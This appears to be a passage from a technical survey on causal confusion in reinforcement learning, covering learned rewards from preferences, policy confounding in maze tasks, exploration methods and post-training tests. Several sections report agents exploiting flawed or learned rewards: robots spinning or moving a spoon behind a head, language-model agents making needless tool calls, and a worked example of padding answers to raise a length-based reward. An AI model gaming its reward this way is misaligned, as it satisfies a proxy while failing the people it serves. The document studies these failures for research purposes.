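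To test whether the reward was responsible, Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary to answer the question. A correct answer was worth 1, so two unnecessary calls cancelled its reward. With the penalty, none of the three search-related cues raised searches by more than 0.3 points. Accuracy on the school problems with the web-index tag was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% without the penalty.

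This supports their explanation, since the habit disappeared once it was penalized. But the penalty was tested only on mathematics problems, where the agent never needed to search, so the results do not show that it would still search when it should. The method also relies on the second model's judgement, which could be faulty. The study used one fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, and ran each condition once for only 30 steps, just under two passes through the 1,000 questions.

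### When the reward itself is learned

The rewards for the coin and for correct answers were accurate, but the agents misapplied what they learned from them. In many tasks nobody can write down an accurate reward, so researchers train a network to estimate one from people's preferences. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for causal confusion in learning rewards from preferences. The network may learn to reward a cue that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour, and an agent that maximises the learned reward will then pursue that cue even if the agent's own training works perfectly.

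The usual method shows someone two recordings of behaviour, A and B, and asks which is better. It assumes that the probability of preferring B is

P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the total reward of each recording. A network learns the r that makes the recorded preferences most probable, and an agent then trains on that reward.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with three simulated robots. One had to reach a target with its arm, another to feed a person with a spoon, and the third to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers knew the true reward for each task and used it to generate 52,326 preferences. They then compared agents trained on the reward learned from these preferences with agents trained on the true reward.

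| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, agent trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, agent trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward of the first agent | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the second agent | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the first agent earned more of the learned reward than the successful agent did. It had therefore learned to maximise the wrong quantity, rather than failing to learn.

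In the recordings for the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore favoured a small signed distance instead of a small absolute distance, and Tien and colleagues' robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head. To illustrate, let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The rewards −d and −|d| are identical when d is zero or more. At 10 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward, −|d|, is −10, but the learned reward, −d, is +10, which is higher than the reward of 0 for reaching the mouth.

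The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the recordings, high speeds were slightly correlated with high rewards, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. This weight matters little at ordinary speeds. If each unit of speed adds 0.1, a recording with a speed of 5 gains 0.5, but an agent that learns to spin at a speed of 100 gains 10. Training pushes the agent towards the behaviour with the highest learned reward, and so away from behaviour like that in the recordings, where the network was accurate. Accuracy on new comparisons of the same kind was therefore a poor guide to how the agent would behave. In some cases, a reward network with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

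The large number of comparisons may also overstate how varied the data were. It equals the number of possible pairs among 324 recordings, and comparing the same recordings in more ways does not add recordings in which the spoon goes behind the head.

Tien and colleagues varied several parts of the experiment to find out what made the problem worse. Removing inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. It did not help the feeding robot, whose main problem was the misuse of a relevant input. Errors in the preferences also harmed behaviour, even though accuracy on new comparisons stayed high.

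Missing information had a particularly large effect. When the reward network could not observe the food, it learned to reward bringing the spoon to the mouth, and the robot spilled the food on the way. The robot succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network could observe everything relevant. An agent given the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information missing, so the robot failed because the network had learned the wrong reward.

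Neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem for the scratching robot. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. They also tried a penalty for moving away from the behaviour in the recordings, but the agent exploited the combined reward and did even worse.

The same mechanism could affect language models, which often learn from rewards fitted to people's preferences between answers. Tien and colleagues mention earlier reports of unintended behaviour in language models, though their own experiments involved only robots. Length is an obvious candidate for a misleading cue. Suppose people prefer complete answers, which tend to be longer, and in a set of comparisons the longer answer wins 70% of the time and is always 100 words longer. A reward network that used only length would learn to add ln(0.7/0.3), or about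 0.85, for every 100 words. An agent could then raise its reward by 8.5 by adding 1,000 words of padding. The formula for preferences predicts that people would favour the padded answer by odds of almost 4,800 to 1, although nobody compared such an answer with a concise one.

A reward network that could also detect completeness might rely less on length, but counting words is easier than checking an answer. It could likewise learn to reward headings or a confident tone if good answers in the comparisons often had them. However, if the people who make the comparisons simply like long answers, the correlation is not spurious, because length causes their preference. A more accurate reward network would then only reproduce that preference more closely.

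## Does learning by trial and error protect an agent?

Several of the failures described so far began with data that someone else produced. An agent that learns by trying actions itself does not depend on such data, which removes one source of spurious correlations.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that such an agent measures the effects of its actions directly. Rewards come after actions, so they cannot cause them. An action and a reward could still correlate through a hidden common cause, but an agent has access to everything that influenced its own choice. If x stands for everything the policy used to choose the action a, then

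P(r | x, a) = P(r | x, do(a))

In the earlier drug example, doctors gave drug A mostly to severe cases, so it looked worse in the log even though it was the better drug. Suppose an agent that cannot see severity prescribes the drugs itself. Severity then does not influence its choices, so about half the patients on each drug are severe cases. The agent observes the true recovery rates, about 70% for A and 55% for B.

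This result depends on a condition that Schulte and Poupart call observation-equivalence, which means that the learner's policy and the policy that collected the data use the same observations. A coach who learns by watching a hockey player may not meet this condition. The player's health affects both her decision to shoot and her chance of scoring, and she knows whether she is injured, but the coach may not. Logged data can also meet the condition. The Go program AlphaGo began by learning from games between experts, and both the experts and the program could see the whole board.

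An agent can break the condition by keeping incomplete records. If its policy uses memory but it records only the current observation and action, later training on those records leaves out part of the reason for the action. Online learning is also not enough to answer hindsight questions, which Schulte and Poupart show require a causal model. For example, a player who has just missed a shot may ask what would have happened if she had passed. The miss is evidence about conditions at that moment, such as an unusually good goalkeeper, so the average result of her past passes does not answer her question.

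The equation applies to the effect of an action when the learner uses all of x. The features in x can still correlate with each other, and a neural network may learn to use only some of them.

### A habit in the Frozen T-Maze

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent's own behaviour can create a spurious correlation. In the paper's Frozen T-Maze, the agent starts on the left, where it sees a green or purple signal, and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far right. It receives +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. It always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour.

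Once the agent has learned the task, it may always go up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follow a separate path to each goal. It can then tell from its location which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still reach the correct goal. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used method that updates a policy from actions the same policy has just taken. They then tested the agents in a maze with ice in the middle, which makes agents slip from the upper path to the lower one and vice versa. The return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled on their preferred paths. The researchers plot this drop, averaged over ten runs, but give no figure for it. The rewards indicate how large it could be. An agent that judges the goal only by its location and always slips to the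 other path would reach the wrong goal every time. Apart from the effect of extra steps, its return would be 2 points lower than without the ice, and 1 point lower than if it chose a goal at random.

The ice is new, but the agent could have switched paths in the original maze too. Suau and colleagues therefore call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation, meaning the agent cannot cope with unfamiliar routes through a familiar environment.

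They also checked whether the agents ignored the signal by changing only its colour in the policy's observation history and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the colour made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, the remembered colour strongly affected the agent's choice near the goal, at the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared and the colour mattered only at the start.

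### Why a familiar path needs fewer inputs

A state representation Φ keeps some of the observed variables and drops the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and their own next values, for every state s and action a:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

A representation is π-Markov if the Markov property holds for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. It may need fewer variables than a representation that is Markov for all states and actions, because it must distinguish fewer situations. The end of the T-Maze illustrates the difference.

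| Signal | Path the agent is on | Does the trained agent get here? | Reward for the goal on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Upper | Yes | +1 |
| Purple | Lower | Yes | +1 |
| Green | Lower | No | −1 |
| Purple | Upper | No | −1 |

Location alone predicts the reward in the two situations the trained agent meets, but not in all four. A Markov representation must therefore include both the signal and the location, while after the first move a π-Markov one needs only the location.

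The expected reward at the green goal is +1 under the trained policy. Under the intervention do(at the green goal), which places the agent there regardless of how it would have got there, the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues prove that the policy confounds any representation that is π-Markov but uses only some of the variables that a minimal Markov representation needs. In an extreme case, if the agent never moves under its policy, the representation needs no variables, because the agent always gets the same reward in the same place.

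They describe the policy as the confounder because it influences both earlier and later observations. In the T-Maze, one can also trace the correlation to the colour of the correct goal. This colour determines which goal gives the reward, and it also influences where the agent goes, through the signal and the agent's first move. It influences the agent's location only while the agent's moves depend on the signal, so an agent that moved at random would not create the correlation.

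A policy can also rely on a variable that has nothing to do with the task. In another example by Suau and colleagues, an agent follows a fixed route through a grid and can see both its location and the time. As long as nothing interferes, the agent can choose each move from the time alone, but one delay could cause it to make all its later moves in the wrong places. Other researchers had already found game-playing agents that used a timer or background clouds as cues.

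Suau and colleagues tested two more environments. In Key2Door, an agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It always starts near the key in training, so being close to the door implies that it has the key. In the test, it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the best route stays in the top row of a grid, so the agent can ignore its row number. A diversion in the test forces it into the bottom row. Diversion shows that policy confounding does not require a hidden or forgotten variable, because the agent can see its row at every step. In both environments, PPO's test performance fell late in training, as it had in the T-Maze.

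### More varied experience

On the two usual paths through the T-Maze, an agent has no incentive to keep remembering the signal, because doing so earns it nothing extra. If 2% of training episodes crossed to the other path, an agent that used only its location would lose 2 points in each of those episodes. This loss, which averages 0.04 points across all training episodes, would give the agent a small incentive to remember the signal.

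Suau and colleagues suggest that agents can get such experience from their own past. They trained agents with DQN, which stores experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. A buffer of 100,000 steps included the varied behaviour of earlier policies, and the agents performed optimally in the training and test versions of all three environments. When the buffer held only the latest 10,000 steps, their performance on the ice fell because nearly all the data came from similar policies.

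Random actions also helped. DQN with the small buffer did well on the ice if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random. PPO kept its performance there when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Noise helped in Diversion too, but not in Key2Door.

A calculation in Suau's later paper, *Breaking Habits*, suggests why. In a similar corridor with two actions, an agent that acts at random 20% of the time would make its intended move 90% of the time. If it takes the best action at that rate, it has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the cell beside the door. In Key2Door, the agent would need a long series of unlikely moves to get from the start to the door without the key, whereas a random move in the T-Maze can put it on the other path. More random actions would make the agent reach the door without the key more often, but too many can change which policy is best. For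 instance, the shortest route may run along a cliff and be too dangerous for an agent that sometimes moves at random.

### Why the advantage function can help

Suau found that a small change in the training method can also reduce policy confounding. Methods such as PPO make an action more or less likely according to a weight. The weight could be the action value Q, but most of these methods use the advantage, which is the action value minus an average:

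A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

V(Φ(s)) is the average value of all states with the same representation Φ(s), weighted by how often the agent visits them. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy.

Suppose a particular combination of state and action makes up a share p of the cases in that average, and let Q̃ be the average value of the other cases. The formula then becomes

A(s, a) = (1 − p)(Q(s, a) − Q̃)

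The factor 1 − p reduces the weight of very common cases, so rare ones have relatively more influence. The table shows Suau's figures for Key2Door when the agent is beside the door and its representation contains only its location. Moving right takes the agent to the door, which is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Probability of the best action | Agent has the key beside the door | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
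|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the top row, the average value beside the door is 0.695. The advantage is therefore 1 − 0.695 = 0.305 with the key and 0 − 0.695 = −0.695 without it.

If the agent learns from action values, every successful move through the door has a weight of 1, however routine it has become. A failed attempt without the key has a weight of 0, so it doesn't discourage the move. If the agent learns from advantages, a success in the bottom row has a weight of 0.006, and one failure outweighs more than 150 successes.

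With unlimited samples, weighting by action values and weighting by advantages would lead to the same average update. They differ in practice because an agent learns from small batches, in which it may have the key every time it reaches the door. Action values would then keep strengthening the habit of moving right at that location, while advantages would leave it almost unchanged.

In Suau's experiments, PPO agents trained with action values did badly in the test versions of Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion. Agents trained with advantages did well in both the training and test versions. The same pattern appeared with REINFORCE, a simpler method. Larger batches helped the agents trained with action values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

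These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiments by Suau and colleagues, in which PPO failed even though it used advantages. Suau suggests that the reason is normalisation, a standard step that rescales the advantages in each batch to a common spread. If a batch contains only routine successes, normalisation can turn their tiny advantages into large ones. PPO did worse in the test version of Key2Door with normalisation than without it, which is consistent with this explanation.

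In the T-Maze, agents trained with action values settled on one path for each signal, while those trained with advantages kept using several. Using several paths gives an agent a reason to remember the signal, so advantages may help by keeping behaviour varied as well as by giving rare cases more weight. They cannot help with situations that never occur in training, because there is nothing to reweight. Suau tested only three small environments, all designed to produce policy confounding, and does not guarantee that the resulting representations are causal.

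### Exploring to test a cause

Random actions may take a very long time to produce the one situation that exposes a false link. In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that many online methods suffer from causal confusion when they explore too little. These include methods with a PAC-MDP guarantee, which means that with high probability they act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. The guarantee applies to rewards in the training environment, so an agent can meet it while relying on a correlation that holds there. Even a mild change in the environment could then cause catastrophic failure. Lyle and colleagues propose exploration that tests causal hypotheses, and report that it avoided causal confusion better than existing methods on a range of tasks.

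Volodin and colleagues give the agent a separate reward for finding errors in a causal model. In their grid world, food restores the agent's health, keys open chests, and chests provide the ordinary reward. A linear model learns to predict each feature from the features one step earlier. In two of the three layouts, the agent usually has a key when it eats, and false sightings of food make food an unreliable predictor, so the model wrongly links keys to improved health. The agent can disprove this link by using up its key on a chest and then eating.

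They tried three kinds of reward for such interventions:

- **Links:** the agent earns more when a supposed cause is high and its supposed effect is low. To test whether keys improve health, the reward is the number of keys minus health.
- **Features:** the agent earns more for bringing one feature to a chosen value while keeping the rest of its behaviour similar.
- **Errors:** the reward is the model's squared prediction error, so the agent looks for situations that the model predicts badly.

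After each intervention, the model trains on the new data together with the old. The aim is to find the causal graph G with the smallest error under the policy that is worst for it:

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

Here L_π(G) is the model's prediction error on data from policy π. A graph that relies on keys may have a small average error, but its error is much larger on data from a policy that eats without a key.

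When every object was placed at random in each episode, a random policy was enough to find the correct graph. In a fixed layout where the agent had to collect the key before the food, a random policy and a policy trained on the ordinary reward found it very rarely, if ever. The agent found it more often with interventions, and rewarding prediction errors worked best. The other two rewards worked quickly once the method chose the right link or feature to test, but it often chose the wrong one. In a larger layout with the chest far from the food, the agent never found the correct graph without interventions, and it found the graph more often as the number of interventions increased.

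Volodin and colleagues prove that random exploration is eventually enough to rule out every wrong graph, provided that some graph predicts the data perfectly under every policy. A random policy can produce any sequence of actions, so it will eventually collect data that disproves each wrong graph. When features are noisy, as in their two-route example described earlier, no graph predicts the data perfectly and the guarantee does not apply. Their experiments used features that a person had defined in advance, and measured whether the graph was correct, not whether the agent then performed better.

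### Testing a policy after training

Interventions can also reveal a bad habit after training. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, describe a method that changes individual features and checks whether a policy that ignores some inputs copes better:

1. It finds critical states, which are states with a higher estimated value than any state the agent could reach in one step. These often come just before a large reward.
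2. It trains a network to act with different subsets of the features, much as de Haan and colleagues did for imitation learning.
3. In each critical state, it sets one feature to a new value. It keeps the changes that lead to states the agent has rarely or never visited. With the threshold that Gajcin and Dusparic used, this means at most one earlier visit.
4. It runs the original policy and the policies for each subset for a few steps from the altered state. If one of the latter does much better, the method flags the state.

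The comparison matters because an altered task may simply be too hard. If every policy fails, the method does not blame a spurious correlation.

Gajcin and Dusparic first tested the method on a simulated taxi that must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination on a 5 × 5 grid. They added a description of the passenger that correlated with the destination, then randomised the destination input during training, which forced the policy to rely on the description. They applied the method to 16 critical states, with about nine alterations in each, and it flagged the drop-off states at the four possible destinations. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination does not yet matter.

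In a second test, an agent drove behind another vehicle towards a traffic light. The researchers randomised the colour of the light in training, so the policy learned to copy the vehicle in front. The method flagged one of two critical states, in which the vehicle ahead drove through a red light and the agent followed it. A policy that ignored the other vehicle's action stopped correctly but could not handle the whole task, because an agent also needs to know what the vehicle ahead is doing to avoid hitting it.

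Gajcin and Dusparic then trained new policies that used different features in the flagged situations, and the method found no problem with either policy. In the traffic task, however, they also let the vehicle ahead run red lights during the new training. This gave the new policy experience the old one lacked, so the choice of features may not explain the whole improvement. Because they had built the faulty policies on purpose, the tests show that the method can find a known fault, but not how often it would miss an unknown one.

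The search also takes more computation as the number of features grows, because each added feature doubles the number of subsets. Five features already have 32. Gajcin and Dusparic chose their subsets by hand, using only four for the taxi task and three for the traffic task. This made the search easy, but it relied on knowing which features were suspicious.

The method might miss the habit in the Frozen T-Maze. The agent needs both its location and the signal, so a policy trained without one of them would also fail on the ice. Someone using the method could then conclude that the altered task was too hard, unless a comparison policy with all the inputs had been trained on more varied paths. Changing only the signal, as Suau and colleagues did, is a better test here because it shows directly whether the policy still responds to it.

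### Which correlations exploration can break

An agent breaks the link between an action and a hidden reason for it by choosing the action without that reason. It can also correct an overestimated action by taking it often enough to learn its true value. An underestimated action is harder to correct, because an agent that always picks the highest estimate may never try it again. Ordinary trial and error also discourages an agent from following the brake light as the imitator does, since a driver that never brakes will crash and lose reward.

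Random actions and old experience counteract correlations along the agent's own path if they include enough departures from it, as they did in the T-Maze and Diversion. In Key2Door and in the layouts where the agent usually had a key when it ate, the situation that would have exposed the correlation was possible but rare, so the agent needed a different starting point or a deliberate intervention.

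Even thorough exploration helps only if following the wrong cue lowers reward. The language-model agents described earlier usually lost no reward by searching unnecessarily, so trying other ways to answer did little to discourage the unnecessary searches.

Some correlations are outside the agent's control. If traffic is usually light at night, a car cannot change that by driving differently, although it may eventually meet heavy traffic if it drives on enough nights. In CoinRun, an agent could explore every training level fully and still find the coin only at the end, so the designer has to move the coin to break the correlation.
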